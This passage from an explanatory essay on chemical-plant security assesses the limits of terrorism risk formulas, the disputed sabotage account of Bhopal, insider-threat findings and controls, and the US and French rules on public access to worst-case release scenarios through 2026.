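An employee with a grudge against A may have no interest in B and no way into it, in which case the full gain of 25 would be real. A terrorist group that wants casualties anywhere may well switch to B. But the expected loss to A's owner falls by at least half in every row. If the attacker switches, A's improvement increases the risk to people living near B, so a regulator has reason to look at both sites together.

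Safer design doesn't entirely solve the problem. If A halved its stock, and this halved the consequence, its expected loss would also fall to 25, and the attacker might still target B instead. But the smaller stock would also make accidents at A less harmful, and that benefit wouldn't depend on anybody's choices.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticises the formula on several grounds. One is that the risks it produces cannot simply be added together. For example, two hypothetical sites might have expected losses of 50 and 40, but the total is not 90 if the attacker has the resources for only one attack.

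Another problem is that the three quantities affect one another. Suppose a gate is guarded on half the days of the year, and an attack always fails on guarded days and always succeeds on the others. The average vulnerability is 0.5, but an attacker who watches the gate and comes on an unguarded day will succeed every time, so the formula gives half the true risk.

Publishing the analysis can also change the risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking chooses the third attack, because the defender may have prepared for the top two and the bottom two may be too hard. The ranking is then wrong even if the experts were careful and unbiased, because the attacker used it to choose.

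Two reviews by the National Research Council reached similar conclusions. The 2008 review examined a government assessment of bioterrorism in which experts had estimated the probability of each decision that terrorists might make. The committee said that for problems this complex, the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In one of its proposed models, the government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The two-site example works the same way, except for the last stage.

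The 2010 committee accepted the formula as a way of dividing the problem into parts, but called it "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. That criticism seems right for anyone comparing possible targets. It is weaker for a plant manager who has one site and uses the three terms as a checklist, although the attacker could still choose between parts of the plant.

Several members of the 2008 committee also used the September 11 attacks as an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

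This argument is less convincing than the others, because any event looks unlikely if an analyst describes it in enough detail. Suppose a group is certain to attack and has ten possible targets, ten weapons and ten dates, all equally likely. Any one combination has a chance of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. If every combination would kill 3,000 people, each contributes three expected deaths, but the thousand combinations together contribute 3,000. The multiplication is correct, but it would be a mistake to dismiss each combination without adding them up.

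Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of an engineering failure. In their reply, Brown and Cox agree that an analyst could model what an attacker might learn, but object that the usual calculation leaves this out.

The alternative models need assumptions too. In the one above, attackers want to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. The 2008 committee pointed out that if attackers care more about symbols or publicity than deaths, the number of deaths should be no higher than the model predicts. But the defender may have spent the money in the wrong place.

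### What incident databases show

Past attacks might seem a better guide than experts' guesses. In *Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events in the chemical and process industry*, Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues (2018) gathered 300 security-related events, the largest collection considered here, starting from European and American sources. They found important differences between regions and industrial sectors, and concluded that the industry needs a management system specifically for security.

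A related study, *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances*, also found that the kind of threat varied by sector. Vandalism was strongly associated with the transport of hazardous substances, and theft with oil and gas pipelines. An industry-wide average would therefore be a poor guide to the threat at a fertiliser store, for example. Insiders were responsible for several of the successful attacks.

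*Analysis of Cybersecurity-related Incidents* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2021) covers 82 cybersecurity incidents in the process industry. The collection includes both accidental and intentional incidents, so fewer than 82 were attacks.

These databases show that people do attack industrial sites, so an assessor can't defend a probability of zero by saying that such attacks never happen. But the databases don't give the yearly chance of an attack on a particular plant. Estimating that chance would also require the number of plants where any attack would have been recorded, and the number of years each one operated.

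The counts are probably too low as well. Companies may choose not to publicise break-ins, and attempts that guards stop at the gate may never reach a public source. Investigators can mistake sabotage for equipment failure or never establish the cause. But the collections mix serious attacks with lesser incidents, so not all of the 300 events were near-disasters. A rise over time could reflect better reporting, and a fall could reflect better defences or attackers moving on to something else.

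Even a complete record of past attacks might not predict the next one. Fischhoff warns that old statistics may no longer hold after a new kind of event, and that analysts can't use them without some theory of how things work.

### When no single probability is defensible

An assessor can give a range instead of a single number. Brown and Cox work through an invented example in which an attacker chooses between two attacks, A and B. The attacker and the defender both initially think A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack of either kind would kill a million people if nobody had prepared. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants only for it to succeed.

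If the attacker learns nothing more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should prepare for B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. The example then gives these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
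| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing heavily for A is the worst choice in every row. The defender doesn't know which row is true, so Brown and Cox recommend the option whose worst result is least bad. That option is preparing lightly for both, because a worst result of 144,000 expected deaths is much better than one of 342,000. However, it leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker in fact learns nothing. The method also depends on considering a sensible range of attackers, because an assessor who includes every conceivable attacker will always end up preparing for the most extreme one.

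An assessor can also estimate the risk given an attempt and leave open how often attempts occur, as with the figures of 50 and 40 in the two-site example. The assessor can then ask how likely an attack would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. If a barrier costs $1 million a year and would reduce the expected damage from an attack by $200 million, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. People who can't agree on the chance may still agree on whether it exceeds 0.5%.

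Brown and Cox object that the probability of success "given an attempt" is ambiguous, because an attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than one who doesn't. Anyone estimating this probability should therefore state whether they assume the attacker can watch and wait.

The third approach is to plan by consequence alone. The former chemical security program came close to this, as far as the National Research Council's 2010 committee could tell. More than 29,000 sites answered the department's questionnaire, and it placed about 6,400 of them in its tiers. The ranking seemed to depend almost entirely on possible casualties, and the committee couldn't find out how vulnerability or threat entered into it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took a similar approach to distributing security grants. It set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant and gave threat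 a weight of only 10% or 20%, so population largely determined the result.

Consequences are easier to estimate than intentions, and a ranking based on consequences doesn't go out of date whenever a terrorist group changes its plans. Such a ranking is suitable for emergency planning and for deciding which sites to examine more closely. It is much less suitable for judging security, because a site's score doesn't depend on how well it is guarded. The 2010 committee asked FEMA to at least say openly that it based its grants mainly on population density.

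For most operators, the risk given an attempt is probably the most useful of the three, because it reflects improvements in safeguards and shows which ones are weak. A regulator dividing a budget among many sites needs ranges more, because the attacker's choice of site affects the answer.

### Signs of a bad assessment

An assessor who gives sabotage a probability of zero, or one as small as the figure Wilson found, has usually multiplied failure rates as if nobody could interfere with two safeguards at once. Leaving the estimate blank would be more honest, because readers could see that the likelihood had not been assessed.

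A company may also choose a worst case because it is manageable. Possible signs are a scenario that stays just within what the emergency plan can handle, or a cloud that stops just before the houses. A reader can ask which larger events the team considered and why it rejected them. A good answer would refer to the assumed attacker or to a physical limit, such as the size of the tank. If the team rejected an event because the company could not respond to it, that is a reason to take the event more seriously.

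The 2010 committee warned that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning and decisions. A scenario is probably too far-fetched if no affordable change at the site would affect it and no emergency service would plan differently because of it. Some very severe scenarios are still worth including, because a plant that can't prevent the event may be able to hold less of the chemical.

Too much precision is another warning sign. The Department of Homeland Security showed the 2010 committee an example, using made-up data, in which new protective measures raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department described as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee asked whether that meant fewer deaths, lower costs or something else. It also noted that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse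 the result.

Sometimes an assessor defines the risk too narrowly. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey considered physical damage to its own facilities but not wider social disruption, because its job was to protect the facilities. The committee thought this analysis might be good for the Port Authority's managers but inadequate as an account of the real risk. A chemical company that counts only injuries to its employees makes a similar choice, and people living nearby would want to know that before relying on its assessment.

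## Sabotage by insiders

Most security measures are designed to stop an outside attacker from getting in. An insider already has a pass or a password, and often knows which alarms work and which don't. That is why some rules, including the one for food factories, require companies to consider inside attackers specifically.

Insiders may also cause a disaster without intending one. A terrorist who attacks a chemical plant presumably hopes to kill people, but an employee with a grudge may only want to spoil a batch or embarrass a supervisor, and may not know what else the act could do. The harm then depends more on the condition of the plant than on the employee's intention. A team that asks who on the staff would want to kill thousands of people will probably decide that nobody would, and may wrongly leave insiders out of its assessment.

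### The agreed facts about Bhopal

The most famous example, the 1984 Bhopal disaster, may not have been sabotage. On the night of 2–3 December, about a tonne of water got into a storage tank at the Union Carbide India plant. The tank held roughly 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient that reacts violently with water. Pressure built up until a relief valve opened, and toxic gas spread over the city. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) gives Indian government figures of 15,248 dead and 554,895 injured.

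The plant was losing money, and the company planned to close it at the end of that month. Union Carbide's investigators and the Indian government's disagreed about how the water got in, but both found that:

- workers had not fitted the plates that should have kept water out of the tanks during pipe-washing
- the tank alarms were not working
- the refrigeration system had no refrigerant
- the scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was idle, and the flare, which should have burned it, was out of action
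- the emergency water curtain was ineffective

### Union Carbide's case for sabotage

The company reached its explanation gradually. In March 1985 its officials said somebody might have pumped the water in deliberately. But the chairman, Warren Anderson, said they had not used the word "sabotage" and did not know how the water got in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. Time later reported that the company was focusing on a disgruntled employee who might have wanted to spoil a batch after an argument with his supervisor.

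The fullest version of the sabotage theory of the Bhopal disaster came from Arthur D. Little, a consultancy hired by Union Carbide. In *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, a chemical engineering conference paper, Kalelkar (1988) concluded "with virtual certainty" that the water came through a hose connected directly to the tank. His team could find no explanation for this other than sabotage.

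In *Impressions of Bhopal*, Macleod (2014) calls the evidence for sabotage circumstantial. It consisted of disgruntled employees, a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, signs of altered log sheets, and a general commotion during a tea break. Macleod, a chemical engineer who has visited the site, adds that everyone on shift at the time hotly contests the sabotage account.

Union Carbide also argues that its safety systems would have stopped water from entering the tank by accident. This claim is hard to reconcile with its own investigators' finding that workers had not fitted the protective plates.

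Sandman nevertheless calls the company's evidence "persuasive" in his 1995 column for The Synergist. He thinks the culprit probably wanted to get even for some real or imagined mistreatment and did not mean to kill anyone. According to the company, quoted in Business Standard's *Don't blame us*, the Indian authorities knew who the culprit was but did not prosecute because they were suing Union Carbide and did not want to prove that anyone else was to blame.

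### Why others are not persuaded

The evidence fits more than one explanation. The altered log sheets suggest that someone had something to hide, but operators who had made a serious mistake would also have had a reason to alter them.

The rival explanation, from the Indian government's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, also has problems. It attributes the water to a routine filter-washing job more than a hundred metres away. Critics reply that the pressure was too low to push water that far, that closed valves stood in the way, and that the connecting pipe was dry when investigators drilled into it two months later. Macleod answers that nobody knows which valves were open that night, and that the reaction could have cleared the pipe.

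But even if Kalelkar was right about the hose, the person holding it may not have meant any harm. In a 2016 book the engineer Kenneth Bloch suggested that the operators were trying to clean a leaking valve just above the tank. For days they had been unable to pressurise the tank, which they had to do before emptying it. Washing valves with water was common at the plant, and workers sometimes removed a gauge to do it. On this account, two of the clues that seemed to point to sabotage are signs of a badly planned repair. Some of the operators had recently moved to the unit without full training, so they may not have known how dangerous the water was.

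Macleod argues in the Loss Prevention Bulletin that Bloch's theory consigns sabotage to "the dustbin of conspiracy theories". That seems too strong, because he admits in the same article that nobody may ever know the water's exact route. ETUI-REHS relays New Scientist's argument that internal company documents about unproven technology contradict the sabotage claim. The documents don't contradict it, because someone could also sabotage a badly designed plant.

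### What investigators and courts concluded

Both main investigations had sponsors with money at stake. Union Carbide faced enormous compensation claims from the Indian government. The company's investigators had limited access to plant records and could not question the employees who had been there. A judge-led state inquiry might have been more independent, but the authorities dissolved it in December 1985. India Today reported soon afterwards that government lawyers feared its findings could reduce the compensation.

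That same winter, the chief investigator of India's Central Bureau of Investigation said that no one knew for certain what had happened, according to the newspaper report *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*. A former Union Carbide employee, writing decades later in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, doubts that the whole truth will ever come out and blames interference from vested interests.

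In 1989 the company and the Indian government settled the compensation claims out of court for $470 million. In June 2010 a magistrate convicted former executives of the Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. The seven who were still alive received two-year sentences and immediate bail. The Supreme Court of India later recounted that two groups had asked for a graver charge at the end of the trial, but the magistrate refused. According to DNA's *Synergy of worst of American and Indian cultures to blame for Bhopal*, the magistrate accused the American parent of using a poor country to escape the safety standards it faced at home, and also criticised the local authorities for their slow response.

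The convictions support the claim that safeguards were neglected, but they don't show how the water got in. Managers could have been negligent even if someone else sabotaged the plant. Counsel for the former production manager was still arguing before the Bhopal district court in 2016 that the cause was sabotage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*. Sabotage remains possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "persuasive" suggests.

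### What would follow if it was sabotage

The company's defence in 1985, as Macleod describes it, was that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. This is true of a sufficiently capable attacker. But the saboteur in the company's account only added water. Managers had let the refrigeration, the flare and the alarms fall out of use, and had decided how much of the chemical to keep. Some simple arithmetic shows how much room they had:

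- the stock in the tank, at the plant's maximum rate of use: 41 tonnes ÷ 3 tonnes a day = about 14 days' supply
- the tank was more than 80% full, against a design limit of 50%: 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625, so at the limit it would have held at least 37% less

Macleod argues that if the safety systems had worked as designed, they would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, whatever started it. She is more cautious in a later article, because the gas would probably have overwhelmed the scrubber and nobody knows whether the flare could have handled it. She also thinks many people could have survived by staying indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth, but nobody had told them to.

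The sabotage account would also make the company's treatment of its staff look worse. Workers had protested for a safer plant, and in 1982 the company dismissed the three most active union leaders. If the culprit only wanted to ruin a batch, one of the cheapest safeguards would have been to make sure everyone knew water in that tank could kill people living nearby. Although safety training may help someone who wants to cause a disaster, it may also stop a saboteur who intends much less harm.

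### Doel 4 and the anthrax letters

Investigators have better evidence of a deliberate act at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor. On 5 August 2014, its steam turbine lost about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil in 37 minutes, and the plant shut down. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reported that regulators thought a worker had probably acted deliberately. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that Belgium's threat-analysis chief believed somebody had prepared the act over a long period.

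More than five years later, prosecutors were still asking the public for help and had released a composite portrait of a suspect. The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* put the repairs at over €100 million, compared with an early estimate of €30 million. The investigation ended inconclusively after seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, so the motive is unknown and terrorism remains only a theory.

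The damage was in a non-nuclear part of the plant. An assessment limited to radiation releases could have left it out, even though the reactor stayed offline until 19 December and Belgium struggled to find enough electricity. The case also shows that insiders can be hard to identify, because people allowed in a room leave few signs that they were there to do harm.

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no trial tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from.

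If the FBI was right, the person responsible handled the material as part of their job, and the victims were far from the laboratory.

### What known saboteurs had in common

Single cases can't show which circumstances recur. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, looked for patterns in 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They left out cases where the main aim was theft or financial gain, and traced the rest backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. They found that:

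- 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors, and the other 41% still worked there
- in 92% of cases a particular event or series of events set the person off, most often a dismissal (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%)
- 84% acted at least partly out of revenge
- 80% had already attracted attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work
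- in 31% of cases other people, usually colleagues, knew something about the person's plans or activities

One in five of the insiders had directly threatened harm, but only one of them had threatened the target in person. The others made their threats to people who would not be harmed. A company that waits for a threat to reach the manager will therefore miss most threats.

The insiders in the study tended to hold technical jobs, but the study gives no other profile of the typical saboteur. They were between 17 and 60 years old and included programmers, a graphic artist, managers and executives.

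### The limits of a study of known cases

Nearly two thirds of the 49 incidents were in information and telecommunications, and none took place at a chemical, energy or water company. The harm was mostly to data, business and reputations. Emergency planners preparing for a toxic release can learn from the grievances and missed warnings in these cases, but the percentages may not apply.

Keeney and colleagues found their cases through Secret Service files, news reports and court records, and say that these cases may not be representative. Their collection probably has the same gaps as the databases of attacks on industrial plants, because companies keep some sabotage secret and investigators may mistake some of it for accidents. It would also leave out employees who considered sabotage but changed their minds after somebody listened to them.

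The study can't show how often sabotage happens either. In 1999 neither the FBI nor the Justice Department counted cases, according to Workforce, a magazine for personnel managers, and security consultants disagreed about whether sabotage was rising. Sandman (1999), in *Talking about Worst Case Scenarios*, writes that low morale and sabotage are "often the likeliest catastrophic risks", but he gives no figures.

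The most tempting mistake is to use the warning signs to pick out saboteurs. The study found that 80% of the saboteurs had behaved badly beforehand, but it did not count how many harmless employees did the same. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom will commit sabotage, and that 10% of the others are also late, argumentative or bad at their jobs:

- saboteurs with warning signs, on average: 1 × 80% = 0.8
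- other employees with warning signs: 9,999 × 10% = about 1,000
- chance that an employee with warning signs is a saboteur: 0.8 ÷ 1,000.8 = about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250

Lateness and arguments may be a good reason to ask whether somebody needs help. They are a very poor reason to suspect a crime.

Aggrieved insiders still take revenge on their employers. In August 2025 an American court sentenced a software developer to four years in prison for sabotaging his former employer's network after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. He had arranged for much of the damage to begin when the company cut off his access. But this case became known because prosecutors won it, so it has the same limitation as the older ones.

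### Controls and what they cost

Removing access promptly is the cheapest control. In 26% of the incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied, a former insider could attack because the employer had never disabled their access. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it and the attack happened anyway, sometimes through a shared password. After one man lost his job on a cancer research project, his card no longer opened the door. A colleague assumed the card was faulty and let him in, and he deleted 18 months of data. Companies therefore need to tell the remaining staff who has left. But someone who resigned on good terms and loses access at once can't hand over their work properly and may feel insulted. Removing access also doesn't prevent damage that someone has already prepared, as the 2025 case shows.

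A two-person rule requires a second employee to take part in or approve a dangerous action. Its main drawback is the extra labour. If a one-hour task occurs on each of three daily shifts, the second person adds 3 × 365 = 1,095 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. The rule could also cause harm in an emergency if one operator had to look for another before shutting down the plant. Requiring two people makes more sense for switching a safeguard off than for switching it on.

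The second person also has to be available and independent. At Bhopal, the written procedure for washing pipes called for maintenance staff to help, but the company had cut them from the night shift. In one of the American cases, a system administrator bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. The sabotage that followed cost the company more than $10 million and led to about 80 layoffs.

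Companies can also limit what any one person can do. One saboteur had the only copy of his employer's software, so wiping a single laptop stopped updates for months. Keeping a copy with someone else would have cost very little. Dividing duties is harder in a small company, where one employee may be the only person who understands the equipment. Of the 46 organisations whose size the researchers knew, 19 had 100 or fewer employees.

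Reporting channels let colleagues pass on what they already know. In one case, a dismissed network manager told a former coworker that he was going to take the network down, and then did so for two and a half days. The coworker didn't tell the company's managers about the threat until researchers interviewed them together. Before the man was dismissed, his colleagues had kept quiet about other odd behaviour because they feared for their jobs. A confidential channel might have helped, but people can also use one to settle scores, so someone has to check the reports fairly.

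Fair treatment may prevent the grievances that lead to sabotage. One woman with excellent reviews complained that male colleagues made sexual remarks and overrode her decisions. The personnel department did nothing, and the company later demoted and suspended her. After she left, she deleted data that took 115 employees 1,800 hours to restore. The company had several chances to deal with her complaint, though the complaint doesn't excuse the damage.

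The evidence that treating employees well prevents sabotage is weaker than supporters of the idea suggest. *Workforce* cites a 1996 survey of 350 American retailers in which those with better pay and lower turnover suffered less theft. This finding concerns theft rather than sabotage, and retailers that pay well may also have better locks and managers, which could explain the difference. Employers still have good reasons to treat employees fairly, even if doing so prevents no sabotage.

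### Sandman's four questions, and the problem of trust

In The Synergist Sandman puts four questions to employers, which still make a useful checklist:

1. **Do the company's risk calculations include sabotage and other intentional events?** If they leave it out, somebody should be able to explain why.
2. **Does the company monitor morale as part of risk, and count safety among the benefits of improving it?** Sandman says the link between morale and accident rates is well established. Poor management could be causing both, but then it would still be worth fixing.
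3. **What happens when someone in a high-risk job is visibly distressed?** He asks whether a foreman can move an outraged employee temporarily. The move should not cost the employee pay, or people will hide their distress.
4. **Do the head of risk and the head of employee relations ever talk to each other?** One may know which valve is dangerous while the other knows that the company is about to lay off the people who operate it.

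One objection to the second and third questions is that employees who feel watched may trust the company less, and may stop complaining if a complaint could mark them as dangerous. The company would then lose its best source of warnings and perhaps create the resentment it was worried about.

Suspicion can also hurt innocent people. Electrabel's *Doel 4* reports psychological and social consequences for the operator's employees after the Doel sabotage. During the anthrax investigation, the authorities publicly pursued another scientist for years before clearing him, and paid him several million dollars to settle his lawsuit.

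This objection is strong against monitoring individuals' moods but much weaker against controls that depend on the job. If everyone who works on a dangerous tank, including the plant manager, needs a second person present, nobody has to feel accused. A company can measure morale through anonymous surveys of whole departments. Similarly, Keeney and colleagues say that staff who are dismissed or demoted are less likely to think the company has singled them out if they know it follows the same steps with everyone.

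## Deciding who may see the scenario

Once an operator has written a worst-case scenario, whether or not it covers sabotage, somebody has to decide who may read it. A regulator can give residents, emergency planners and inspectors different amounts of detail about the same event, an arrangement called tiered access. Six options, from the most open to the most closed, are:

| Who sees it | For | Against |
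|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in full | The public can compare sites and put pressure on the worst | An attacker can compare them too, without giving a name |
| Anyone, without the consequence figures | Residents learn which chemicals are nearby | They don't learn whether a release could reach their homes |
| Anyone who comes in person | Staff can check who is asking, and nobody leaves with a file to copy | Few people will make the trip |
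| Nearby residents, on request | The information goes to the people at risk | They have to know that the site exists, and a stranger can give a false address |
| Emergency planners | Responders can prepare | Residents depend on planners who may be inactive |
| Regulators | Fewer copies can leak | Neighbours can't prepare, or check the regulator's work |

Leaving out the consequence figures protects less than it appears to. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a guide for journalists, told readers where to download a free EPA program that estimates how far a release would travel. Anyone who knows the chemical and the quantity can work out a rough distance, then use census figures to find the population.

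A government can also publish totals. When GAO reported that 123 sites each had more than a million people within range, readers learned how large the national hazard was without learning where the sites were.

### The plan to put the scenarios online

EPA originally planned to post the offsite consequence analyses on the internet, including the number of people each release could reach. The FBI, the CIA, fire chiefs and members of Congress objected for nearly a year, and in November 1998 the agency dropped the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won’t Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*. EPA still maintained, in a letter to House Commerce Committee chairman Thomas Bliley, that terrorists might target chemical plants "even without the sensitive data on the Internet".

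Keeping the data off EPA's own website did not ensure that it stayed offline. Government lawyers advised that the Freedom of Information Act obliged EPA to give the complete filings, including the worst cases, to anyone who asked, and that person could then post them on a private site. The FBI had suggested a CD-ROM that left out the sites' names and contact details. Researchers could have studied the data, but a family could not have used it to learn about a nearby plant.

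Bliley's committee held a hearing in February 1999 titled *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios: A Roadmap for Terrorists*. The National Safety Council reported that in May, a month before the first filings were due, EPA was still saying it would send paper copies on request.

That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted public access to the offsite consequence analysis but not to the rest of the filing. The Act also required the government to assess, before writing permanent rules, how much internet posting would increase the risk of crime and how much it would reduce the risk of accidents.

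### The Justice Department's assessment

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) covered the crime half of the work. The department concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial chemical release was "both real and credible". It based this on trends in terrorism and on the interest that terrorists and other criminals had shown in weapons of mass destruction.

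The department argued that publishing the filings would offer attackers "one-stop shopping", because they could pick the best targets from about 15,000 sites in one place. It considered the internet the most dangerous way to release them, because people could read them anonymously. It thought that making readers identify themselves would deter some of those with bad intentions, but it saw no way to do this online. It had similar worries about any paper or disk version that someone could easily convert and post online.

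EPA did the other half. It found that public disclosure of the plans would probably reduce both the number and the severity of accidents.

The two agencies wrote a joint rule in 2000 that tried to respect both findings. Some critics thought it too open. In *Internet, EPA and Terrorism*, a newspaper opinion piece, Logomasini complained that Congress had weakened an earlier bill. She wanted a law that stopped anyone from putting the data online, and feared that the rule might ensure the data was posted there.

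### The reading rooms

Under the joint rule, a person must show identification at a federal reading room to read a paper copy of a worst-case analysis. Visitors may take notes but may not make photocopies. According to EPA, a visitor can see the analyses for up to ten sites a year anywhere in the country. Beyond those ten, visitors can see the analysis for every site whose danger zone extends into the area covered by the emergency planning committee where they live or work.

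This follows the Justice Department's reasoning closely. A resident can find out about every nearby plant, but somebody who wants to rank plants across the whole country can't do it quickly or anonymously. The main drawback is inconvenience. EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally far from the communities at risk, so a shift worker without a car has very little chance of using their legal right to the information.

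Residents have two easier ways to learn about the risk. The company may publish its own analysis, because the restriction applies to officials and not to the site. EPA has also run the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which lets people check whether an address might be within reach of a release. Most residents would want to know this first, and they can find out without anyone being given a list of targets.

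### Changes from 2017 to 2024

The 1999 restriction has stayed in place. The later disputes are about whether companies must hand over the other parts of a filing, such as the chemical names and accident history.

| | What companies have to provide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | Hazard information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request, and a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident | EPA repealed the duty to answer requests before companies had to comply |
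| 2019 rule | The public meeting only | EPA replaced it in 2024 |
| 2024 rule | Hazard information to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply |
| 2026 proposal | No information on request; EPA would publish a fixed list on its website | Not final |

In 2019 EPA argued that its earlier rule had "underweighted security concerns". Most of the information was already public somewhere, but the agency relied on the Justice Department's assessment to say that collecting it in one place created a danger, because a consolidated file "may present a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities of a facility".

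The 2024 rule was a compromise that let people within six miles of a facility request information about it. EPA chose six miles because 90% of the toxic worst-case distances fall within that range. At the other 10% of sites, which are presumably among the most dangerous, some people within the worst-case distance live too far away to qualify. Companies also had to keep a record of each request for five years, so nobody could ask anonymously. At the same time, EPA opened the RMP Public Data Tool, a website that has most of each filing but not the offsite consequence analysis.

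Because the deadline is in 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), no company has yet had to answer a resident's request under either the 2017 or the 2024 rule. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) confirms that most of the 2017 changes never went into effect. Nobody can yet tell from experience whether the requests would help residents or criminals.

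### The proposal of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to change the program for the fourth time in ten years, by the count in The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). Companies would no longer have to answer requests. EPA would instead write into the regulation what its website must show for each site:

- the names of the regulated substances, with their safety data sheets
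- the accident history
- whether the site responds to releases itself, how it would notify people, and the name and telephone number of the local planning committee
- the dates of planned emergency exercises

EPA would remove the map from the website and let people search only by county or facility name. In the Federal Register, the agency said it wanted to "balance information transparency and better protect sensitive chemical information". It added that the limited search "could mitigate the risk of criminal activity".

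There is a reasonable case for the website. It works the same way for every plant, residents don't have to write to a company and wait, and they can find plants they had never heard of. EPA estimates the change would save $12.8 million a year. Writing the list into the regulation would make it harder for a later administration to remove the website quietly.

EPA's security reasoning is weaker. EPA says in the same notice that it is "not aware of any new data showing a correlation" between access to sensitive filings and crime. It also cites the Toxics Release Inventory, its register of routine emissions, as proof that it can publish data about sites and chemicals without increasing the security risk.

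The proposal also fits badly with the assessment EPA relied on in 2019, in which the Justice Department was most worried about anonymous readers on the internet. EPA would now abolish the route that records who asked and keep the website, which doesn't. The website holds no consequence figures, so keeping it may not matter much, but it is odd to call the change a security measure.

Removing the map would probably hurt residents more than attackers. Someone planning an attack can still search county by county, and may need only a list of every site in one crowded county. A family living near a county line could easily miss a plant half a mile away on the other side.

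EPA suggests that people who want to know more can ask their local planning committee. In a 2023 survey that it cites, states and territories reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status:

- 1,236 ÷ (2,554 + 1,236) = about 33%

So roughly one committee in three may have nobody to respond. EPA hopes the website will at least show where these committees are. The proposal would also end the duty to provide information in other languages. EPA justifies this partly by cost and partly by an order that made English the official language of the United States.

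EPA asked for comments on the more drastic option of taking the website down permanently. It acknowledged that the Freedom of Information Act is an obstacle, because the Act requires agencies to post records that people have requested three or more times and are likely to request again.

EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The agency extended the comment period to 11 May, and in August Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. According to its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the proposal "would not address the risks of non-accidental chemical releases".

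### France after 2015

France tightened access after attacks on two industrial sites in 2015. On 26 June, a delivery driver killed his employer and drove a van into the Air Products gas plant at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, near Lyon, causing an explosion. On 14 July, two storage tanks caught fire at a petrochemical site in Berre-l'Étang, near Marseille, and investigators found signs of explosive devices.

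The government told local officials to review what they published about hazardous sites. An instruction of 6 November 2017 set up a form of tiered access. Officials could publish general information, such as a site's activity and the nature of its hazards. They could let people with a legitimate interest consult some of the more sensitive material under supervision, without giving them a copy. They had to withhold details that would directly help an attacker.

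The attack near Lyon gives only limited support for restricting documents. The driver made regular deliveries to the plant, so he already knew where it was and how to get in. Publishing less about the plant would not have stopped him, though a procedure at the gate might have. The Berre case is harder to judge because nobody has publicly established what the attackers knew or how they learned it.

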